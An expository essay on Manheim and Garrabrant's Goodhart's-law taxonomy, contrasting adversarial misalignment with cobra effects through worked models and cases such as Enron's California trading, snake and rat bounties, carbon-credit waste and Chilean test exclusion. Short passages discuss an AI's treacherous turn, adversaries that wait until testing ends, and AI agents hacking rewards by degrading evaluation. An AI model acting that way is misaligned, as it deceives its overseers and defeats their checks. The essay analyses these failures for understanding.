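# Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes of adversarial Goodhart: adversarial misalignment and cobra effects

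## The classification and how to sort a case

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (one way of counting the money in circulation) whose past relation to incomes and prices looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a blog on central banking, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney, he made the offhand remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Some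 evidence for this soon followed. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a comparison of developed economies in which, country by country, the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the untargeted ones. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

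Several mechanisms fit that slogan, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to separate them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They describe a regulator, meaning whoever selects, rewards or intervenes, and a system that can be in many states. Each state has a value G, the goal, which is what the regulator cares about. The regulator cannot observe G, so it acts on a metric M, which it can measure. In the simplest case, it picks a threshold c and keeps the states where M is at least c, as a university hoping for good students might admit every applicant at or above a certain exam score. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization makes the statistical relation between M and G collapse.

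Three of the mechanisms can occur with no agent other than the regulator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Garrabrant worked, illustrated them in its announcement, *New paper*, using height as a metric for basketball skill.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + X, so selecting for high M also selects for high X. This happens with any inexact metric. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3". If G and X are independent and have equal variance, a candidate two points above average on M is on average only one point above average on G.

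Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the metric M into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. The model of that relation may be a good approximation only near the ordinary data, or the relation itself may change at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

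Causal Goodhart requires an intervention in which the regulator acts on some cause and thereby changes the relationship between M and G. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller has made this mistake. So has a planner who relies on a wind model to put up so many windmills that they slow the wind. The most direct form is metric manipulation, in which the regulator sets M itself, like a teacher who alters test scores without changing what students have learned. A quick check for the causal type is whether the problem would disappear if the regulator only selected existing cases with a high M. For example, a coach who selects people who are already tall does get better players on average.

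### One adversarial type becomes two

The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent. Garrabrant first described it in a December 2017 post, "Goodhart Taxonomy", using V for the true goal and U for the proxy. Suppose an agent A has a different goal, W, which competes with V for the same resources. If you optimize U and A knows it, A has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, and so to stop them from coinciding with high values of V. The example, which MIRI repeated, is that aspiring NBA players might lie about their height.

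This definition requires another agent, a conflicting goal and knowledge of the proxy, but it doesn't specify how the agent came to care about the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant use that difference to separate the two subtypes. In adversarial misalignment, the agent has its own aims, which the regulator does not know about or is not wary enough of, and it applies selection pressure knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. Their formal case is the Campbell's law model, named after Donald Campbell's warning that social indicators tend to be corrupted once people use them to make decisions. In cobra effects, the regulator tries to recruit the agent by offering an incentive that ties the agent's goal to the metric, and leaves the optimizing to the agent. In symbols, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the metric, M. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about a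 colonial bounty on dead cobras that people earned by breeding cobras.

### Three questions

A reader with a real failure in hand can recover the paper's classes by asking three things in order.

A case is adversarial if the action of another agent, whose goal differs from the regulator's, broke the link between metric and goal. Otherwise it is regressional, extremal or causal. The classification therefore depends on who counts as the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant note that their example of a teacher who alters scores is causal Goodhart only if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher answers to somebody else's metric, the teacher is an agent and the case is adversarial.

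A case is a cobra effect if the regulator changed what the agent wants, usually by offering a reward, and adversarial misalignment if not.

One question in sorting a case is whether the agent raised the metric by intervention or by selection. An agent intervenes when it changes a cause, and selects when it only chooses among states that exist anyway. The distinction separates the two named forms of cobra effect, normal and non-causal. It matters very little for classifying adversarial misalignment, where the agent can work through any of the three basic mechanisms. According to a footnote to the paper's Campbell's law model, which is based on selection, the agent could get the same effect by altering causes, and the difference may not be critical.

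| Did another agent break the link? | Did the regulator change what it wants? | How did the agent act? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Regressional, extremal or causal Goodhart |
| Yes | No | Selection or intervention | Adversarial misalignment |
| Yes | Yes | Intervention | Normal cobra effect |
| Yes | Yes | Selection | Non-causal cobra effect |

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) starts from the fact that students near the front of a classroom typically get better grades. If the teacher seats the worst performers in front, the relation will probably disappear. This is causal Goodhart, because no other agent contributed to the change. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on seat position, the result is a normal cobra effect, in which students have a new reason to move forward and grades become a poorer guide to learning.

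Two invented variants fill the remaining rows. In the first, the teacher quietly picks prize candidates from the front row, and one student who has noticed this moves there. The teacher was not trying to get anyone to move, so this is misalignment. In the second, the school pays a tutor for every front-row student on the tutor's list, hoping to reach the keen ones. The tutor moves nobody and signs up whoever already sits there, keen or short-sighted. This is a non-causal cobra effect, and the underlying failure is ordinary regressional Goodhart.

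### Where the line runs

The second question is the easiest to get wrong, because almost any selection that agents care about gives them some incentive. In Garrabrant's original definition, whoever optimizes a proxy provides "an incentive for adversaries". If any such incentive counts, the basketball hopeful who lies about his height is responding to a reward, the contract, and adversarial misalignment could be left with no cases.

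In the paper's description of a cobra effect, the regulator uses the agents' actions "as a way to optimize, while not acting themself". A case can therefore be sorted by whom the regulator relies on to move the metric. A coach who prefers tall players selects them himself and isn't relying on anyone to grow, so a player who lies about his height belongs under misalignment. The colonial officials in the cobra story, by contrast, relied on other people to kill snakes. Some cases are mixed. A university that publishes its entry score is selecting applicants, but may also hope that publishing the score will make them study harder. The paper has no rule for such a case, and it seems fair to file it under both.

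A looser rule, which fits most cases but fails for forgery, is that misalignment exploits the regulator's response and cobra effects exploit the metric itself. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post from the same period, Manheim describes misalignment as letting the agent "hijack the regulator's optimization". The cobra breeder, by contrast, doesn't care what the officials do next as long as they pay per snake. Forgery breaks the rule when, for example, a teacher secretly raises a nephew's marks so that a university that admits on marks will let him in. The teacher has tampered with the metric itself, but the case is misalignment because the university never offered the teacher anything. If the same teacher raises marks to collect a bonus that the school district pays on them, it is a normal cobra effect by way of metric manipulation.

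The agent does the same thing in both stories, so "cheating" is not a useful class for telling them apart, and the paper does not include it as one. The word describes how an agent behaved, while the second question is about what the regulator had done beforehand.

### Objections to the category

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticized Garrabrant's original list on three grounds. The adversarial type seemed too broad to be very useful, and the regressional type seemed not to be Goodhart's law at all. The adversarial type was also defined in terms of agents, while the others were defined statistically, which makes it hard to show that the four types exclude one another and cover every case.

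The complaint about the regressional type matters here because a non-causal cobra effect may be just a worsened regressional one. The essay argues that height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, since seven-footers are still better at basketball than shorter people on average. It concedes that a correlation usually drops within a restricted range, but the drop can be larger than this concession suggests. If goal and noise are independent normal variables of equal spread, metric and goal correlate at 0.71 over the whole population, but at only about 0.32 among cases more than two standard deviations above the mean on the metric. Whether that counts as a "collapse" is partly a matter of definition, but a regulator trying to rank the cases it has already selected would notice the difference.

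The essay softened its position on breadth, accepting "adversarial" as a good category that needed subdividing and tentatively suggesting some subtypes. A reward can have its maximum in the wrong place. It can also have the right maximum but the wrong slope at some point before it. For example, if a tax is 10% on incomes up to $100,000 and 15% on the whole income above that, a person earning $100,000 keeps $90,000, and a raise of $1,000 cuts that to $85,850. Or the agent can corrupt the information that the principal receives, as executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae did when bonuses for reported earnings led them to inflate the earnings statements. These distinctions are useful, but they all concern how someone who delegates a task can get the agent's incentives wrong, so they subdivide only cobra effects and not adversarial misalignment.

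Manheim answered in December 2019. He pointed out that the joint paper had already split the category, and said that he and Garrabrant had always thought adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other types and needed more work. He also denied that all such cases are principal-agent problems, since some are tragedies of the commons and in others one agent directly corrupts another. His main point was that every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

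If that is right, it deals with the worry about mixed definitions better than the essay's own answer, which was to accept the untidiness. "Adversarial" would then describe who caused the failure, while the other three types describe how the relation broke. Attempts to fit the types into other schemes, before and after his reply, ran into the same problem. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, placed the regressional, extremal and causal types in a scheme of AI safety problems but were unsure about the adversarial one, because an adversary can exploit any gap between objective and proxy. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts failures by which part of a causal model the regulator got wrong, and treats the adversarial type as a special case of an environment that changed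 after the regulator had learned about it. This leaves out the fact that the change was aimed at the regulator. Researchers still find that information worth keeping. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites the four variants to separate benign drift from optimization that seeks out the gap.

### Manheim's five failure modes

Manheim himself was not content with the split. In a draft of September 2018, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he called the paper's adversarial part incomplete and too focused on the pair of agent and regulator. The finished version, Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, drops the regulator and speaks of agents in general, any of which may come to harm through what the others do. It lists five modes:

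1. Accidental steering: several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee. Two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, drove an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
2. Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals still clash, as when research groups spend on competing for grants what they could have spent on research.
3. Adversarial misalignment, which the list itself labels "adversarial optimization": an opponent understands the victim's model and picks the cases where it performs badly. A chess engine may choose the openings in which the other player is weakest.
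4. Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence, such as invented reviews, or hides true evidence.
5. Goal co-option: an opponent controls the system that the victim runs on and changes its reward function, its data or its output.

The first two modes need no hostility, and accidental steering can happen even among agents whose goals agree, so part of this list lies outside adversarial Goodhart. The boundaries between the hostile modes are also not firm. The 2018 draft put the Campbell's law example under goal co-option, but the 2019 paper moved it to adversarial optimization.

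Manheim now lists cobra effects after the five modes, among the circumstances that induce or amplify failures. He argues that paying other agents is not fundamentally different from the other modes but can create or magnify any of them. The change follows from a new sorting criterion. The 2018 classes depend on what the regulator did to the agent's goals, while the 2019 modes depend on how the victim's model of the other agents fails. If a salesman whose bonus depends on star ratings posts fake reviews of his own products, the 2018 scheme classes this as a normal cobra effect. The 2019 scheme classes it as input spoofing, with the bonus as the incentive.

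## Agents with aims of their own: adversarial misalignment

In adversarial misalignment, an agent that nobody has hired or promised anything acts on the system first, anticipating the regulator's selection. Manheim and Garrabrant list three ways it can do damage. It can add to the noise in the metric. It can push the system to extremes. Garrabrant pointed out in his 2017 post that extremes suit an adversary because it only has to tamper with the few states that score highest. Or it can intervene on a cause, so that the regulator's later choice has a different effect. Manheim gives the example of "momentum ignition" in financial markets, where a trader makes real trades to start a price movement, others misread the movement and follow it, and the first trader profits from the change in price.

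Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's warning about "corruption pressures" to this subtype because choosing an indicator is enough to make people try to corrupt it. The match is loose, since Campbell did not exclude corruption prompted by a reward.

### The Campbell's law model

The formal model has two lines, with R for the regulator and A for the agent:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The first line is ordinary regressional Goodhart, with X as the noise in the regulator's metric, M_R. In the second, the agent scores each state by M_A, which is its own goal multiplied by X. The agent discards the states where M_A is low, and the regulator then selects from the rest using M_R.

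Suppose a company hires people by their test scores. G_R is an applicant's ability, and X is a knack for tests, which raises the score but is useless at work. A recruiter draws up the list of applicants and wants the company to hire people with high G_A, which is loyalty to the recruiter. The recruiter lists applicants for whom G_A × X is high, which happens when loyalty and knack are both well above average or both well below it. The list therefore contains loyal people who test well and disloyal people who test badly. When the company gives its test, most of the disloyal people fail and the loyal ones get the jobs.

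According to Manheim and Garrabrant, if X is normal with mean μ, the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero over all states and becomes positive among the states that the regulator selects. The zero correlation needs two extra conditions, that X is independent of G_A and that μ is zero, because under independence the covariance of G_A and M_A is μ times the variance of G_A. If X is still independent but has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and G_A is standard normal, the correlation is already 0.71, and M_A is a decent proxy for the agent's goal before the regulator does anything. Manheim's 2019 version of the model accordingly describes the agent's metric as "a purely parasitic choice", useless to the agent without the regulator's selection, which fits the case where μ is zero.

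Now let G_R, G_A and X be independent standard normal variables, and let the company hire everyone who scores above 2, which is about 8% of all applicants. Among those applicants, the correlation between G_A and M_A rises from zero to 0.87. The averages among the people hired depend on how the recruiter has filtered the list:

| Recruiter keeps | Share of the list that passes | Mean score (M_R) | Mean ability (G_R) | Mean loyalty (G_A) |
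|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0 |
| M_A above 0 | 8% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| M_A above 1 | 15% | 2.75 | 1.01 | 1.25 |

In all three cases the average loyalty on the recruiter's list, before the test, is zero. The filter alone gains the recruiter nothing.

The middle row shows that hijacking can happen without damage. Keeping M_A above 0 just means keeping people whose loyalty and knack have the same sign. About 96% of those who pass the test have a positive knack, so nearly all of those hired from this list are on the loyal side. But the spread of knack on the list hasn't changed, so the company gets exactly the ability it would have had without the filter. By the paper's definition this is hardly a Goodhart effect, because the relation between metric and goal is intact. The stricter filter does cause damage. It requires a product above 1, which is unlikely when X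 is small, so the people left on the list have more extreme knacks. The average knack among those hired rises from 1.32 to 1.73, and they pass the test with less ability.

The recruiter could do better by listing only people whose loyalty is above 1. That would give an average loyalty of 1.53 among those hired without reducing the ability the company gets, but the list would be visibly skewed. With the sign filter, an auditor who checked loyalty alone, or knack alone, would find the same distribution as in the general population, and could detect the filter only by checking the two together. Concealment therefore seems the best reason for an agent to use such a roundabout metric, although Manheim and Garrabrant do not suggest it.

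### Steering the victim toward noise

The loss of ability in the recruiter's case is an unintended side effect. In another model from Manheim's 2019 paper, the opponent wants the victim to do badly. The victim wants a quantity x to be high, and the opponent wants it to be low. The victim sees only X, a noisy reading of x whose scatter depends on another quantity, y. The opponent sees both X and y. It selects cases where y is large and X is low, and the victim then takes the highest X available.

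To see the effect of the scatter alone, suppose x is standard normal and the victim picks the best of ten readings. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the winning reading averages 2.18 and the true value behind it averages 1.09. If the opponent has steered the victim to cases where the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the winning reading averages 4.87, more than twice as high, but the true value averages 0.49, less than half what it was.

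A victim who knew y could correct for this. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant recommend a Bayes estimate for ordinary noise, which pulls unreliable readings toward typical values. Here it would divide the noisier readings by ten. But the correction depends on a prior, the victim's assumptions about which values and errors are likely. They doubt that a prior can be relied on to expose the flaws in proposals heavily optimized to look good under it.

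### Enron and the California power market

Manheim's real-world example is an electricity market in which a computer program sets output and prices by known criteria. A power plant owner who knows the program can time maintenance to move the price. Manheim writes that the energy company Enron did this legally.

The historical record supports the first part better than the second. Nix, Decker and Wolf (2022), in *Enron and the California Energy Crisis*, reconstructed the affair from emails and 380 transcribed calls. California opened its new wholesale market in 1998. A consultant associated with Perot Systems, which had designed the market's automated protocols, was advising power companies on how the protocols would behave and how to profit from them. Tim Belden, who ran Enron's California trading desk, attended a presentation and took notes. In May 1999, in what he later called an experiment,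 he offered 2,900 megawatts through the Silver Peak line, which could carry only 15. This let him see how the system cleared the congestion. The experiment cost Californian customers an estimated $4.6 million to $7 million, and Enron settled for $25,000.

The maintenance trick came later. The Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron’s Power Plant Rigging* quotes a call on January 16, 2001, in which an Enron trader asked an employee of a Las Vegas plant to "get a little creative" and find a reason to shut down. They agreed to give maintenance as the reason. The 52-megawatt plant was shut down for several hours the next day, while rolling blackouts cut off about half a million homes and businesses in California. As Nix and colleagues explain, the excuse let Enron out of a delivery it had already scheduled, while its traders were withholding power to keep prices high across the western states.

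The word "legally" is hard to defend for this shutdown. The market's rules explicitly prohibited gaming, and in 2003 the federal energy regulator revoked Enron's authority to trade wholesale power at market rates. Three senior traders pleaded guilty to criminal charges, though these were not based on the Las Vegas plant. According to the Department of Justice's *Transcript of Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson News Conference* (2002), the charge against Belden centred on false information, including schedules that made uncongested power lines look congested. Manheim may have had lawful planned outages in mind, and the classification doesn't depend on whether the shutdown was legal.

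Enron's schemes fall under different subtypes. The Las Vegas case is adversarial misalignment by the causal route, because California paid nobody to shut down plants and the traders raised prices by cutting supply. But California did pay traders to relieve congestion, so Enron produced a cobra effect when it created congestion to collect those payments.

### Is being selected already a reward?

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, raised a case in 2019 that is harder to classify, in which researchers write about the applications of their work to win grants. The funder is selecting proposals, which suggests misalignment, but a grant is also money, so it looks like a reward for raising the metric.

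The paper's equations don't settle this. A cobra effect adds the regulator's metric to the agent's goal, but a researcher who gets paid if the proposal scores above a threshold also values the metric, at least up to that threshold. The recruiter in the Campbell's law model cares only about who has high scores, not about the scores themselves. Many everyday examples of misalignment, including the basketball player who lies about his height, resemble the researcher's case more than the recruiter's.

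The earlier test, whom the regulator relies on to move the metric, can be applied here by considering what would happen if no researcher reacted to the funder's preference for applications. A funder looking for applied projects that already exist would choose better, because only people with real applications would mention them. If theorists add a hopeful paragraph about medicine to get past this funder, that is misalignment. Another funder might announce the same preference to draw the field toward applied work. This funder would fail if nobody reacted, so here the same hopeful paragraph is a cobra effect. Selection rewards the researcher in both cases, but only the second funder is using it as an incentive.

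The distinction matters in practice because the first funder could stop telling applicants what it scores, while the second has to make its preference known to attract anyone.

### Remedies and their limits

Garrabrant suggested secrecy as one of two remedies in 2017. An employer might not tell staff which metrics it uses to assess them. This removes the step in the Campbell's law model where the agent sees M_R before choosing M_A. If the hiring company secretly switched to a second test, just as accurate but with errors unrelated to the first test's, the recruiter's filter would achieve nothing, and those hired would average 1.32 on ability and zero on loyalty.

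Garrabrant expected secrecy to fail against a superintelligent adversary, but ordinary traders got around it in California. They had help from someone close to the designers, but an agent can also learn a rule by testing it, as in the Silver Peak case. Manheim cites work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues on "stealing" machine-learning models, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to queries. Some regulators can't keep their rules secret because companies need to know how a market works before they can bid in it.

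Garrabrant's other idea was to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have little or no control over the result. Suppose you want to go to Mars, among other things, and run a complicated search for a good plan. An adversary inside the search might propose building a superintelligence that gets you to Mars and also kills you. If you ask only for the fastest trip, that plan may lose to one without the adversary's additions. But the fastest trip probably involves acceleration that no human can survive, so you would die from extremal Goodhart instead. Garrabrant said this was not a good plan, but it was the best he had.

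The idea also fails if the agent can influence the proxy or the pool of candidates. In the hiring example, if the recruiter keeps M_A above 0, average loyalty among those hired is 0.40 when the pass mark is 0 and 0.74 when it is 2. It approaches 0.80 as the pass mark rises further, so a tougher test serves the recruiter slightly better.

Optimizing less hard is not much of a defence either. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. Manheim thinks such methods can prevent accidental over-optimization but do not protect against an agent intent on exploitation. For example, if the hiring company filled one job by drawing at random from everyone who passed, roughly as a quantilizer would, the recruiter's filter would work just as well.

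That leaves better measurement, which helps as long as the agent can't make measurement worse. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates a "Goodhart regime", where the evaluation is fixed and an AI agent shifts effort toward what it covers, from a "Campbell regime", where the agent also spends resources producing outputs that are hard to assess. The paper conjectures that improving the evaluation may be self-defeating in the second regime, because a capable agent could degrade it faster than the principal improves it. The Campbell regime resembles Manheim's noise model, except that the agent raises y instead of looking for cases where y is already high.

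### Why the failure is hard to see

A regulator who watches only the metric may think all is well. Under the recruiter's stricter filter, nearly twice as many applicants pass and the average score of those hired rises, but their ability falls by almost a quarter. Under the weaker filter, the company's figures for scores and ability don't change. The company would notice a problem only if it looked at something it wasn't selecting for, such as whom its new employees take orders from.

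Adversaries are harder to detect because, as Demski and Garrabrant argue, they won't want to start manipulating until testing is over. The same logic underlies the treacherous turn, where an AI behaves well until it has the power to stop. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four types of Goodhart effects to appear in rough order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal and extremal, and adversarial last. Good results under light optimization are therefore weak evidence that no adversary is present.

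Enron's traders were less patient than this. They experimented early, and the California Power Exchange, which ran the new market, investigated Silver Peak and found that it had violated the rules. The traders then moved to less conspicuous schemes. When prices soared in 2000, the rise had many innocent explanations, including drought, hot weather, rising demand and a cap on consumer prices that left customers no reason to use less. The federal regulator investigated using mainly market data. It reported in November 2000 that the market was open to manipulation but that it could not substantiate any specific case. The details came out later through a memo by Enron's own lawyers describing the traders' strategies.

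## Agents paid to raise the metric: cobra effects

California's payments for relieving congestion gave Enron's traders a new goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write such a change by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's goal:

new G_A = old G_A + M_R

The old goal stays in the sum, so the agent still cares about its time, money and comfort, and will raise the metric in whatever way sacrifices the least of them. The regulator's goal, G_R, doesn't appear in the sum. The regulator is relying on M_R to keep tracking G_R while the agent works to raise M_R.

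The paper gives this equation for both forms of cobra effect. In the normal form, the agent then intervenes on a cause, Y, that the regulator's model left out or treated as constant, while in the non-causal form the agent only selects.

Suppose nine pupils at a school average 260 on a test and a tenth scores 160, so the school's average is 250. The district pays a bonus if the average reaches 260. A teacher can change the tenth pupil's score to 260, which is a normal cobra effect by metric manipulation, or tell that pupil to stay home on the day of the test, which is a non-causal cobra effect. Both raise the average to 260 without any pupil learning more.

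### A bounty in numbers

Suppose a village pays a bounty for dead snakes. One villager has 57 hours to spend, and each hour is worth 1 to him in other work. Wild snakes get harder to find as he catches more, so the first takes him one hour, the second takes two, and the nth takes n. He may also be able to breed snakes, at six hours each. When two options pay equally well, he prefers snakes to other work and hunting to breeding.

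| Bounty | Can he breed snakes? | Wild snakes killed | Bred snakes killed | Village pays | Cost per wild snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes or no | 5 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | No | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | Yes | 6 | 6 | 120 | 20 |

At a bounty of 5, he stops after the fifth snake, because the sixth would take six hours and earn him only 5. Breeding a snake also takes six hours, so it loses money too. At a bounty of 10 with no way to breed, he catches ten snakes in 55 hours. If he can breed, he stops hunting after the sixth snake, because catching a seventh would take seven hours and breeding one takes six. Hunting takes 21 hours, which leaves 36, enough to breed six more snakes.

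Breeding therefore raises the village's count from ten to twelve, while the number of wild snakes killed falls from ten to six. If the village doubles the bounty from 5 to 10, it pays an extra 95 and only one more wild snake is killed.

The metric shows no sign of this beforehand. While the bounty is below 6, the villager hands in only wild snakes, so the count perfectly measures what the village wants, and a cautious trial at 5 would have been a complete success.

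In the colonial story, the officials cancel the bounty and the breeders release their snakes. If that happened here after the villager had killed his six wild snakes but before he had killed the bred ones, the snake population would return to its original size. For the population to end up larger than before, as it does in the story, breeders have to release more snakes than the hunters caught.

### Did anyone breed cobras?

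In the popular version of the story, a British official in Delhi put a bounty on cobras, people farmed them, and the administration gave up when it was getting too many skins. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told it on a Freakonomics podcast, which The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012) quotes. According to The Juggernaut's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, there is little evidence that the story is true. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book of that name.

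Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake rescue organisation, searched old newspapers and government files for evidence that people bred cobras for rewards. The earliest allegation in its *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* comes from Madras, which began paying two annas (an eighth of a rupee) for each venomous snake in 1872. The monthly count rose from 74 that March to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. That September, a newspaper reported an allegation that people had bred cobras for the money, but added that there seemed to be no limit to the wild snakes they could catch. The society thinks the real reason for the cut was the bill, which had reached £15,728 in a year.

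Officials then took the idea into account. In 1877 the Bombay government rejected higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, though it cited no case of anyone doing so. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the practice, and the society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, called it "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office who favoured bounties, wrote that breeding would never pay because venomous snakes take so long to grow. The society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

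This was a dispute about the threshold, which is 6 in the example above. Fayrer thought that breeding a snake cost far more than any likely reward, while the Bombay government thought that a modest increase would make breeding profitable. Who was right may have depended on the province. By 1878 the reward for a snake was one anna in Madras and two rupees, 32 times as much, in the North-West Provinces. In Bengal, two annas was roughly a day's pay. At that wage, breeding a cobra for the Madras reward was profitable only if it took less than half a day's work, but breeding one for the North-West Provinces reward could take up to sixteen days. Delhi, where the modern story is set, was then part of Punjab, which paid two annas.

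Fayrer's reason is weaker than his conclusion. Phipson reported that people often collected snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim the reward if the young were venomous. He thought the government should encourage this. But if hatchlings earned the reward, nobody had to raise a snake to full size. Phipson's point about confinement is a better objection, because no reward could make breeding profitable if the snakes won't breed. The lack of records doesn't prove that nobody managed it, but officials worried about breeding for years, and a farm large enough to matter would probably have appeared in their files.

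The effect would be better named after rats. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared plague and paid a few cents for each rat's tail. As the historian Michael Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, more than 20,000 kills were reported on the peak day. After three months the authorities discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing rodents into the city from the surrounding region.

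### Factories that made waste in order to destroy it

The best-measured normal cobra effect arose under Joint Implementation, a Kyoto Protocol scheme that let developed countries earn tradable carbon credits from projects that cut emissions. Two of the greenhouse gases it covered, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), are waste products of chemical plants. They trap so much heat that a plant could earn thousands of credits for each tonne it destroyed, and the credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas.

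Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports what Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found at Russian plants. One plant, HaloPolymer Perm, also made SF6 as a product. Its waste SF6 came to 2% of its useful SF6 before it could earn credits, and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, when it could. Schneider estimates that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. A credit was worth more than €20 in 2008 but less than €1 by 2015.

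For example, a plant that makes 100 tonnes of useful SF6 would have released 2 tonnes of waste without the scheme. With the scheme, it destroys all its waste and collects credits for 16.9 tonnes, of which 14.9 tonnes, or 88%, would otherwise never have existed. The buyers of those credits may then emit the equivalent amount themselves, so the scheme adds to total emissions. The waste rate, which the plant changed, fits the paper's description of Y as something constant in the structure that the regulator first considered.

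The evidence about motive is indirect, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. Waste can rise for innocent reasons, such as worn equipment, but at these plants it rose without a matching rise in useful output. An earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), examined plants in the Clean Development Mechanism, a larger scheme for developing countries. The plants made the refrigerant HCFC-22, with HFC-23 as waste. They produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it than when they could, a pattern that worn equipment wouldn't explain. Schneider also found that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the plants made, which suggests that some of them were making HCFC-22 in order to claim credits for the waste.

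### Choosing who takes the test

The non-causal form is harder to illustrate. Manheim and Garrabrant give no example of it, and Adam Shimi asked for a concrete one in 2019. A good candidate is a school that gets money for high average scores and can influence which pupils take the test.

In 2008 Chile began paying schools a supplement for each disadvantaged pupil, worth about 60% of the basic voucher. To keep it, schools had to meet targets for their results in national tests. Sánchez (2016), in *The Design of Vouchers and Schools' Strategic Behavior*, compared districts with many and few disadvantaged children before and after the reform. By 2011 the reform had made pupils in the bottom quarter of their school's grades 14.7 percentage points less likely to take the tests, but had no effect on pupils in the top quarter. The estimate describes a district where every pupil is disadvantaged,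 so the change in a typical district was smaller. General absence can't explain the missed tests, because the reform raised the same weak pupils' attendance over the year by 4 points. Schools risked very little by keeping them home on test days, since there was no penalty for it.

*Beyond Exclusion* (Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet, 2026) separates the effect of the test from the effect of the rewards attached to it. Chile also runs pilot tests with nearly identical procedures but never calculates schools' results from them, and the study used daily attendance records to compare pilot days with real test days. Attendance among the weakest tenth of second graders fell by 6 to 8 percentage points on real test days but did not change on pilot days. The drop had mostly disappeared by sixth grade. Exclusion accounts for only part of the distortion. Stronger pupils were more likely than usual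 to come to school for the real test, and surveys suggest that they more often knew the date and told their parents.

Whether telling a child to stay home counts as an intervention depends on whether the states are schools or pupils. If they are schools, it is an intervention, because attendance is one of the causes of a school's average, and this is another normal cobra effect. If they are pupils, the school has only selected among them and left each child's knowledge and score alone. The paper doesn't say which level to use, but the pupil level seems more natural here, because a test score measures what a pupil knows and the school hasn't interfered with that relation.

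The damage is also smaller than the word "collapse" suggests. Cuesta, González and Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Distorted quality signals in school markets*, estimated what absent pupils would have scored and found that absences raised the average school's result by 2.7 points, or 0.10 standard deviations. A uniform gain would not have changed the rankings, but the gain varied between schools, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, compared with 27.7 for the scores themselves. If the gain was unrelated to a school's real quality, the reported and corrected averages would still correlate at about 0.99.

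Even so, small errors matter near a cut-off. Chile pays bonuses to teachers at schools that win a contest based largely on test scores, and Cuesta and colleagues calculate that 13% of this money goes to the wrong schools each year. But the distortion showed no relation to the teachers' bonuses, while it was larger where government funding depended on scores. The case for a cobra effect is therefore reasonably good for the government funding and poor for the bonuses.

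The policy had some success. Reading and maths scores rose by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations over six years, and Hofflinger and von Hippel (2020), in *Missing children*, attribute about half of that rise to the accountability programme. They also found that many schools inflated their ratings through absences.

### Remedies for incentive schemes

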